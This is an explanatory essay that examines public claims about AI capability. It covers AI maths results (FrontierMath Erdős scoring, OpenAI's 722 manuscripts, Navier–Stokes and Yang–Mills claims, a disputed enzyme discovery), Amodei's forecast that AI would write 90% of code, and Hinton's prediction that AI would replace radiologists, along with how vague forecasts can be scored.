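| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that for any fraction, however small, some of these sets have a largest member below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

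Astra first disproved the conjecture during the official run, but Epoch removed the solution from the score because it cost $405 at Astra's true prices, above the $300 limit. OpenAI hadn't yet published those prices at the time of the run, so Epoch used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices and accidentally gave Astra almost twice the intended budget. A company that chooses its examples after seeing the results isn't bound by such a rule.

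Adamczewski and Bloom take their main argument for fixed conditions from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who objected that "successes are announced and failures are not". Readers then know how many problems were solved but not how many were attempted. Ten published solutions could come from 20 attempted problems, a success rate of 50%, or from about 330, a rate of 3%. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) noticed that it hadn't disclosed how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

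Selective reporting also distorts costs. Astra's two official solutions cost $218 and $247. But Epoch spent roughly $20,000 on the whole run, including the 66 failures, so it paid about $10,000 per solution. Someone who published only the successes could truthfully report a price more than 40 times lower.

A selected success shows that an AI can solve such a problem at least once, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls results of this kind an "existence proof". The fixed test adds a rough estimate of how often it happens. If the 68 conjectures were a random sample of similar problems, 2 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 10%. The difference between Astra and the other models on problems 74 and 126 is probably real, because Astra solved both every time it tried and each of the other models failed at both. Two successes against none in a single run would not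 rule out luck.

The score may well understate mathematical ability, because a model that finds a correct argument can still reach its spending limit before it finishes translating the argument into Lean. The score also doesn't show how original the solutions are.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They included claimed progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

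OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics manuscripts have been checked to different degrees. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledges that some of the others may contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports the first withdrawals. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* attributes them to a sign error and adds that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the total, but this is a minimum and not an error rate, since specialists still have many unformalised proofs to check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly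 serious ones.

Bad writing slows this work down. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at gave other authors better credit.

The significance of the results depends partly on where the questions came from. Some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. These mathematicians suggested that the model had posed the problems itself, and OpenAI didn't answer when the magazine asked. If they are right, some of the problems may have been open only because nobody had tried to solve them. A correct answer to such a problem would still be new, but much weaker evidence of ability than solving one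 that had defeated experts for decades.

This time OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had posed to the model. There were roughly 4,000, so the 372 families suggest a success rate of about 9%. The true rate could be higher or lower, because OpenAI published only what it judged significant and some families report partial progress. Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too, which would show where the model fails.

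There is less evidence on autonomy. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it hasn't published the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat this claim as "unverified" until others can use the model and replicate the results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists as exceptions to the standard procedure a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, whose write-up a person edited, and a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

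Readers who relied on one news report could also have misjudged how much outside support the release had. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish. Engadget wrote that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed the findings.

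Epoch's 68 conjectures provide a better check on part of the release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October, many through OpenAI's manuscripts. Bloom chose the conjectures for their difficulty and interest before anyone knew which would be solved, so solutions to them are stronger evidence of ability than solutions to problems that OpenAI or its model selected. But they don't give a score comparable with Astra's 2 of 68, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it spent on each problem.

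### The Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI had made a more ambitious claim on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for deciding whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that such a flow can break down. The proof uses a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, which the official problem allows, but it doesn't show that a fluid would break down without one.

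The case that the result is correct is fairly strong, because OpenAI published a Lean proof with its paper. However, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. It is therefore reasonable to trust the theorem more than the published explanation. Two months after the announcement, mathematicians were still trying to follow the reasoning. The Clay Institute hadn't accepted the result when International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* appeared in September, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

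Nobody appears to have proved the theorem before, but Scientific American reports that the approach came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Two others, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had also been working on the subject for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions and got no answer on that point. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It considers it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule it out. Mathematicians can compare the proofs,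 but can't check whether the data was used without access to the training data.

The agents did a great deal of the work, but OpenAI's staff guided them, so "AI agents found the proof" is a better description than "an AI solved the problem by itself". About 10,000 agents ran at once in the group that found the proof, and they reached it 88 hours after the first agents started. The staff began the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, and they assigned different versions of the problem to different groups. When some agents solved a related problem, the staff moved others onto Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

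### The enzyme dispute

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and a rival's earlier work may be recorded in laboratory notebooks. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

The two accounts can agree that the enzyme system exists and still conflict about who discovered it. Other laboratories can test how the enzymes behave, but their experiments won't show who knew what first. The group's dated notebooks could establish when it made its findings, and a record of what it told Claude could show how much was left for the model to add. If the group is right, Claude may still have contributed a useful step, and "helped discover" is vague enough to cover almost any contribution. Anthropic could make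 the claim checkable by naming the step and publishing the exchanges that led to it, with the group's permission for any that contain its work.

### After a false claim

Some commentators drew conclusions about AI progress in general from the 2025 mistake. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Seven months later, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. This time Bloom contributed remarks that OpenAI published with the result, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes. He and Adamczewski count it among three AI solutions that together mark a "watershed moment".

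Weil's post was poor evidence about what AI could do because the error was in how OpenAI's staff described the results. It is a reason to slightly lower one's estimate of GPT-5 in October 2025, since OpenAI would probably have announced ten real solutions instead if it had them. But it gives little reason to expect later models to fail.

The deleted post is a better reason to doubt OpenAI's next announcement, particularly when outsiders can't see the proof. A public Lean proof requires little trust in whoever produced it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. This is part of another Clay Institute problem. But OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before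 releasing it. Until then, outsiders can judge the claim only by OpenAI's record, which includes both the post and a Navier–Stokes theorem that has so far held up.

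## The prediction that AI would write 90% of code

Mathematicians could check OpenAI's claims because a conjecture is stated exactly, but a forecast can include a number and a date and still be inexact. In March 2025, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, how AI would affect jobs. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei described a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

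Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, or whether a line counts when AI suggests it or only when a team adopts it. He said that programmers would still decide what to build, how to design it and whether it was secure, and that they would be more productive until AI took over those tasks too. Press reports soon changed the claim. Fortune (2025) turned "the code" into "all the code produced", and wrote in a photo caption that AI would write all code within a year, omitting his "may".

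### Five readings and their outcomes

The deadlines fell in September 2025 and March 2026. The table treats the twelve-month statement as a firm forecast of at least 95%. This is harsher than the wording deserves, because the statement said only that this may happen, and such a forecast can't be proved wrong.

| What counts as "the code" | September 2025: 90%? | March 2026: essentially all? | Latest figures: 90%? |
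|---|---|---|---|
| All code worldwide, including suggestions nobody kept | Almost certainly not (about 40%, a rough estimate) | Almost certainly not (20–40% at most businesses in January) | No data |
| Code worldwide that reached production | Almost certainly not (20–25%, same estimate) | No data, but very unlikely | No data |
| Code at leading AI companies | Not at Google (50% in late 2025) or Anthropic; no data for OpenAI | Not at Google (50% in late 2025, 75% in 2026); no data for OpenAI | Not at Google (75%); probably at Anthropic; no data for OpenAI |
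| Lines merged at Anthropic | Probably not (about 50% in October) | No data for March; probably not (over 80% in May) | Probably (over 90% of "contributions" in September) |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Unclear (nearer 90% than 50% in October) | Unclear ("pretty much 100%" in January, according to one manager) | Probably ("90% or more", according to company leaders) |

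Worldwide estimates are poor because most code is private and nobody counts it. Six months after the prediction, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F and, citing industry surveys, estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the true share would have to be more than twice Claude's 40% estimate for the prediction to be correct. The following January, Fortune (2026) gave a similar range of 20–40% for most businesses other than Anthropic.

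Suggested code and adopted code differ because developers discard or rewrite many suggestions. Suppose that AI suggests 900 lines, developers keep 360 of them, and they write another 100 by hand. AI wrote 90% of all the lines produced, but 78% of the lines in the finished program.

Company figures are more numerous but hard to compare because, as Thubron warns in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, some companies count new code and others count shipped code or any work in which AI helped. Thubron lists Google at 25% in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and 75% in 2026, some Microsoft projects at 20–30%, Airbnb at about 60%, and Snap at more than 65% of new code. The payments company Chime went from 29% to 84% in four months, but it counted code that developers shipped with AI assistance.

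Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested the prediction at Anthropic, the most favourable place for it, about seven months after Amodei spoke. Ryan Greenblatt concluded that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but only about half across the company. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one counted any code that was at all useful, including scripts run once and thrown away. Outsiders can't check his estimate because he relied partly on private conversations with staff, but it fits between the figures Anthropic later published for Claude's share of merged code, which were in the low single digits before February 2025 and over 80% in May 2026.

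Anthropic says this 80% is lower than its leaders' "90% or more" because the leaders also count scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged into production. The 80% is also conservative, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work. Other software automatically generated some of the remaining 20%, so people wrote less than 20% of the merged lines.

The newest figure comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, where the company reports that Claude made over 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of edits. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how much of Claude's code reaches production without human changes, and it acknowledges that nobody outside the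 company has verified several of its operating figures. Still, a company takes legal risks if it misleads investors in a prospectus, so the figure deserves more weight than an executive's remark in an interview.

### Amodei's defence

In September 2025, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. His prediction would be false at the lower end of that range. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Journalists reported the first answer. Greenblatt doesn't blame them, because Amodei could easily have corrected the record, and concludes that Amodei's offhand statements deserve little trust even on simple matters of fact. He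 also thinks that people often misread Amodei, particularly by ignoring the word "may".

By early 2026 Amodei had narrowed his defence. In *Dario Amodei*, an interview with Patel, he said that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. Even this was probably false at the six-month deadline counting only merged lines of code, though it may have been true if throwaway scripts are included.

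Greenblatt interprets Amodei's range of three to six months as about a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for failure. A forecaster who had given failure a 75% chance would have assigned about 2.1 times as much probability to what happened, an advantage of 1.1 bits in the logarithmic scoring that Greenblatt uses (one bit is a factor of two). He guesses that his own margin over Amodei would have been a little over one bit. That is a meaningful loss for Amodei, but one question isn't enough to show which of two people forecasts better.

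The prediction was also much more accurate about direction than about timing. If "contributions" in the prospectus roughly means merged lines, AI's share of code at Anthropic rose from near zero to 90% within 18 months of Amodei's prediction. Greenblatt had expected this to take 9 to 15 months, and the figure of over 80% after 14 months is too imprecise to show whether he was right. Anyone who had expected the share at Anthropic to stay below half until late 2026 would have been further off than Amodei.

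### What a share of code leaves out

Patel objected that compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all the lines the machine runs. Programmers didn't disappear as a result. Amodei agreed, and called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". He ranked it as the weakest in a series of milestones, followed by 100% of lines, 90% and then 100% of whole engineering tasks (including testing and writing memos), and finally 90% less demand for engineers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports his earlier argument that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers".

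AI's share of code can rise without AI replacing any human work. If a team writes 100 lines a day by hand, and AI adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is 90% and the team types as much as before. Anthropic's figures don't rule this out. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. Just under 20% of that code was not credited to Claude, and this part could be as much as 1.6 times an engineer's whole output in 2024. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the volume in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, so a remainder of nearly 10% could be about 4.5 times the old output. Engineers probably type far less than this, because of the automatically generated files and the gaps in tracking, but the share doesn't show how much less.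 The share is also a poor measure of recent change, since code per engineer rose more than fivefold between the two quarters while the reported share rose by only about ten points.

Writing code also takes up only part of the working week, so the work that AI doesn't speed up limits an engineer's gain just as it limits a company's. An engineer who spends 20 of her 40 hours writing code would still need 22 hours if AI wrote 90% of it. If instructing the AI and checking its results took another 8 hours, she would need 30, a speed-up of only 1.3 times. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck.

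The volume of code is a little more informative than the share. In a METR note, Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that new code is as good and as concise as the old. The simplest economic model then gives

gain in research output = M^β,

where M is the growth in code and β is the former share of time spent on it. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the gain is about 2.8. Kwa shows that this result hardly depends on how easily code can substitute for other research work. For elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2, the gain stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

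The results are that stable only because the factor happens to be 8. With the later factor of 45, the same equations give results from 3.7 to 12.2 over the same range of elasticities, so we can infer less from the larger factor about how much research gets done. At the low end, AI would also have to make coding about 550 times as fast per hour, which is hard to believe.

Kwa's assumption about quality is also doubtful. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per finished change when they could use AI, so AI code may be wordier. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers his estimate for Anthropic to about 2. Some of the additional code may also add little to the research, like the dashboard in METR's earlier example. Kwa still thinks the gain from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

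### What vague wording costs

Amodei's "I think" and "may" leave readers to guess how confident he was, and such guesses can differ widely. Sherman Kent, a historian who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what probability they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

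Kent's poll was informal and covered only one small group. But its members had the same evidence and had chosen the words together, so strangers who read a transcript will probably not agree more closely on what the words mean. The failure of the twelve-month forecast should hardly count against Amodei if "may" meant 20% to him (a Brier score of 0.2² = 0.04), but the forecast was a bad miss if it meant 80% (a score of 0.8² = 0.64).

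In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes experts who defended failed predictions by saying that they had been almost right, that they had been right but too early, or that some outside shock had intervened. Such replies may be sincere and are sometimes correct. Vague forecasters rarely need them, because a claim that something "could" happen isn't contradicted if it doesn't happen. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner discuss a well-known prediction from 2007 by Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, that the iPhone had no chance of "any significant market share". He didn't define "significant", and people usually leave out the estimate he gave in the same interview, 2–3% of all mobile phones. That estimate was too low, but much less absurd than the short quotation suggests.

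Even rounding has a cost. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament and replaced each numerical probability with the value of a broader category, like those behind phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely". The forecasts became less accurate on average. The reason is easy to see in the Brier score. If an event has probability p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

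p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

Suppose a forecaster knows that half of her events have a 2% chance and half have an 18% chance, and she knows which are which. If she reports those probabilities, her expected score is 0.084. If she calls all the events "unlikely" and readers take that to mean 10%, her expected score worsens to 0.090. The loss is small, but it comes from leaving out a distinction she knew.

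The study supports using numbers for probabilities, but its organisers had defined in advance what would count as each outcome. In Amodei's case, the missing definition matters far more than any rounding, because a reader who knew he meant exactly 65% would still have to decide whether a discarded script counts as code.

### A version that could be scored

Amodei could have made four separate forecasts in March 2025. The 65% is Greenblatt's inference, and the other probabilities are invented.

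1. AI models will write at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic merges into its production code in September 2025 (65%).
2. The same will be true at Google (20%).
3. The same will be true at the median of 100 software companies, drawn at random from a published list (5%).
4. AI models will write at least 98% of the lines that Anthropic merges in March 2026 (30%).

All four need the same counting rules. A line counts as the model's if the model generated it and nobody changed it before the merge. Following Greenblatt's method, the count excludes synthetic training data and code that models produce during their training. It includes work that people would never have done by hand, provided it is the kind of work they might do. Each company publishes its count within a month, and an auditor inspects a random sample of the lines that the tracking system couldn't attribute.

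A result near the threshold can depend on these rules. In a hypothetical codebase, the tracking system attributes 83% of lines to AI, 6% come from automatic file generators, and 11% have no known author.

- If everything counts, AI's share is 83%.
- Without the generated files, it is 83 ÷ 94, or 88%.
- If the auditor then finds that AI wrote 5 of the 11 points with no known author, it is 88 ÷ 94, or 94%.

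The forecast is wrong under the first two rules and right under the third. Amodei could make the result depend less on the choice of rule by forecasting the share itself, such as a median of 92% with an 80% chance that it lies between 60% and 97%. A share of 89% would then be nearly right, and 50% would be a clear miss.

On the evidence above, all four forecasts would probably have failed. Their average Brier score would then be 0.14, better than the 0.25 of someone who answered 50% every time. Someone who gave all four a 90% chance would have scored 0.81. Amodei's original statement doesn't show whether he was closer to the forecaster who scored 0.14 or the one who scored 0.81. People who took it as a claim about all the world's code think he was badly wrong, while those who took it as a claim about Anthropic think he was a few months early.

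### When vague reports help and precise ones mislead

A forecast can meet every rule above and still measure something unimportant. Companies often measure lines of code because they are easy to count, but a manager who wants to reach 90% can tell engineers to make even trivial edits through the AI. Greenblatt suspects that some AI use at Anthropic already has purposes other than speed, such as testing the company's own product. A precise number can also apply to an unusual group. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said that AI had written at least 95% of the code at about a quarter of the companies in its winter 2025 intake. New companies have little old code, so readers can infer hardly anything from this figure about AI's share of the code at a bank.

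A precise figure can also make a weak source easy to miss. The Information's 20–25% came from a chatbot's reading of surveys. A practitioner's loose remark in the same article may be just as useful. Rahul Sonwalkar, founder of the AI company Julius AI, said he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90% of front-end code, the part of a website or app that people see. Readers can't score his remark as right or wrong, but they can take from it that front-end code is a good place to look for heavy AI use.

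Other vague reports came before good data. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, wrote on X that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. Fortune (2026) also quotes him as saying that he had made no edits by hand for more than two months, and had shipped 22 pull requests on one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. The company-wide figure was probably too high for merged code, and Cherny has an interest in promoting the product. But he knew whether he had typed any code himself, and colleagues could check the pull requests. An outsider who took the post as a sign of rapid change would have been right, months before Anthropic published its production figure.

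Suppose a reader gives a 10% probability to the claim that AI will soon write most of the merged code at large software companies, and thinks a post like Cherny's is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Seeing such a post raises her credence to about 18%. She is still far from believing the claim, but 18% could be enough to justify asking a few companies for their merge records, which would take little effort and might change her credence much more. Greenblatt's investigation began similarly, with remarks from Amodei and an Anthropic employee that didn't match what he had heard elsewhere.

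Greenblatt worries that his own criticism will teach executives to avoid specific predictions, since a vague one would have been safer for Amodei. To counter this, he promises to praise people who make short-term predictions that others can judge. He would like Anthropic to forecast, 3 to 12 months ahead, which engineering tasks AI will complete on its own and how much it will speed up the company's engineers. Both are harder to measure than lines of code, but forecasts of them would be more useful to someone deciding how many engineers to train or hire.

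## The prediction that AI would replace radiologists

Amodei predicted how much code AI would write, and he expected programmers to stay useful for a while afterwards. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI who later won a Nobel Prize, went straight from what AI could do to what hospitals should do about it. He told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. The podcast Data Skeptic quotes Hinton as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that "it might be ten years". The shorter deadline passed in 2021, and the longer one falls in November 2026.

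### Images, jobs and advice

The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the talk, separates the prediction that AI would diagnose scans from the advice to stop training radiologists. The advice also assumes that hospitals would need few radiologists once machines read scans better. Hinton didn't state this assumption, but he came close when he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down.

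| Part of the statement | By 2021 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI reads scans better, on narrow tests | Correct for some conditions | Correct for many conditions |
| AI reads scans better, across everything a hospital sees | Wrong | Probably wrong |
| Hospitals need few radiologists | Wrong | Wrong |
| Hospitals should stop training them | Bad advice | Bad advice |

The best evidence for Hinton's prediction came within about a year. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, an article by Deena Mousa first published in the magazine Works in Progress, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists in benchmark tests for hundreds of diseases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 radiology models, about three-quarters of all medical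 AI devices.

Most of these models look for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans. If Hinton meant all scans, and "completely obvious" meant 95% confidence, his five-year forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. The verdict for 2026 is less certain, because Mousa's figures stop in 2025 and she expects models trained on many tasks to widen coverage.

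The claim about jobs was clearly wrong. In 2025, US residency programmes, in which doctors train as specialists, offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, 4% more than the year before. Vacancy rates were at a record high, and the number of radiologists had kept rising. Their average income was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. US consumer prices rose by roughly a third over that period, so if Mousa's 48% doesn't account for inflation, the real increase was closer to 10%.

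Good advice also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose, with an invented ratio, that lacking a radiologist whom patients need is three times as harmful as training one whom nobody needs. Hospitals should then stop training only if the probability that they won't need the person exceeds 75%. Hinton's own range also made the advice doubtful, since someone who finished five years of specialist training in 2021 would still have had five years of work before the later deadline. The forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* has a fuller version of his remark, which includes the claim that "we got plenty of radiologists already". The record vacancies are also evidence against that claim.

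Hinton has corrected himself more than once. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. This narrower forecast no longer supports his advice to stop training radiologists, because hospitals still need to train people for the rest of the job. In June 2026 he went further and called it "a bad prediction" in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a summary of a conference session, reports that he thinks he was off by a factor of about three, which would turn five years into fifteen and move the date to 2031.

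### From a better reading to a lost job

A model that beats radiologists on a benchmark can be less accurate on scans from other hospitals. Mousa reports drops of as much as 20 percentage points, partly because hospitals use different equipment and record data differently. Among models from 2024 whose developers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Training sets also leave out blurred images and uncertain diagnoses, so they contain too many easy cases. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

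Accurate software must also improve doctors' decisions. In 1998, the FDA approved early software for reading mammograms after trials in which doctors did better with it than without it. But in a later study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, doctors at the seven clinics that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. One possible reason is that doctors took the lack of a prompt as an all-clear. In a 2004 trial, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest for tumours the software had missed. These numbers don't apply to today's tools, which are far better, but testing software on its own still can't reveal this kind of failure.

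Removing the doctor would avoid the problem, but regulators set stricter requirements when nobody checks the result. The maker of an autonomous tool must show the FDA that the tool will reject scans it can't read reliably. IDx-DR, which screens for eye disease caused by diabetes, accepts only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and refers the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. A company that retrains its model needs new approval, so tools in hospitals lag behind the best models.

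Insurers are another obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of US malpractice payouts, and many insurers now cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed. The company behind IDx-DR avoids this problem by accepting liability itself. Payment rules can either encourage or discourage the use of software. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying for the mammogram software in 2001, and radiologists earned $7 more per screening if they used it. By 2010 they used it for about 74% of mammograms, although it appears to have helped little. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

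Even software that clears all these hurdles takes over only part of the job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If the other work grows in line with the number of scans, the number of radiologists a hospital needs, relative to today, is

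N = V × (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ s),

where V is the number of scans relative to today and s is how many times faster reading becomes. If AI makes reading instant and the number of scans stays the same, the hospital needs 64% as many radiologists. If scans rise by 56%, it needs as many as before.

A rise of that size has happened before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. In the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Doctors order more scans when results come back sooner. Hinton now gives this growth in demand as one reason for his mistake. But faster scanners also contributed to the earlier rise, and another is not guaranteed.

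A commenter on Mousa's article objects that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. If scans could be read instantly, a radiologist who spends 90% of her time reading them would have only 10% of her work left, and the number of scans would have to increase tenfold to keep her fully employed. The commenter thinks regulation and payment rules explain radiologists' job security better than demand does. The employment figures can't separate these explanations, because all of them have applied at once. The difference matters for other professions because software developers, for instance, don't need a licence, and nobody has to insure each of their decisions.

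### Which part Hinton was qualified to judge

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) describes experts who pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. He defines expertise as having enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions are "hybridized", which means answering them takes evidence or skills from more than one field. An expert who notices that she has the evidence and skills of only one of those fields has a reason to be less confident. That reason does not apply if she has good grounds to think the other field has nothing relevant to offer, her own evidence is conclusive, or her skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks such grounds are rare.

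Hinton's own field covers how quickly neural networks would improve at recognising images. Failure on unfamiliar data is also a machine-learning problem, so he could have foreseen part of the trouble with reading scans. But the number of radiologists hospitals would employ also depends on medicine, economics, law and insurance. Gans similarly places the prediction about diagnosis within Hinton's expertise and much of what the advice depends on outside it.

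Hinton's account in 2026 fits this diagnosis. He told Big Technology that he hadn't known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his picture of the profession on a former student with a medical degree who didn't much like people and took a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. A doctor who had chosen to do a doctorate on neural networks was not a typical radiologist. Hinton could have stayed within his field by making the claim conditional, for example by saying that hospitals should train fewer people if reading scans is nearly the whole job and demand for scans is fixed. Others could then have checked the two conditions.

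Trespassing is a reason to doubt a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that experts can justify trespassing more often than most philosophers allow, provided that they know whom to defer to and take those people's views seriously. Gans, who isn't a radiologist either, found Hinton's argument compelling when he heard it. But when he and his co-authors researched the subject for their book *Prediction Machines*, they identified five roles that people would keep in medical imaging, at least for some years, and decided that the advice didn't obviously follow. Medical training didn't guarantee a better answer. Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* reports that Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer doctor, predicted in 2017 that radiologists would soon be out of work.

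Radiologists knew how they spent their days and which images were hard to interpret. But they also had careers to protect, so their word alone that AI couldn't replace them is weak evidence. Their specific complaints are stronger evidence because other people can check them. In KevinMD's *AI is not a threat to radiologists* (2025), someone who interprets images calls test comparisons between AI and doctors "meaningless" because they don't reflect clinical practice. The drop in AI's accuracy between hospitals supports this complaint, but "meaningless" goes too far because the tests did show that software could learn to recognise these diseases.

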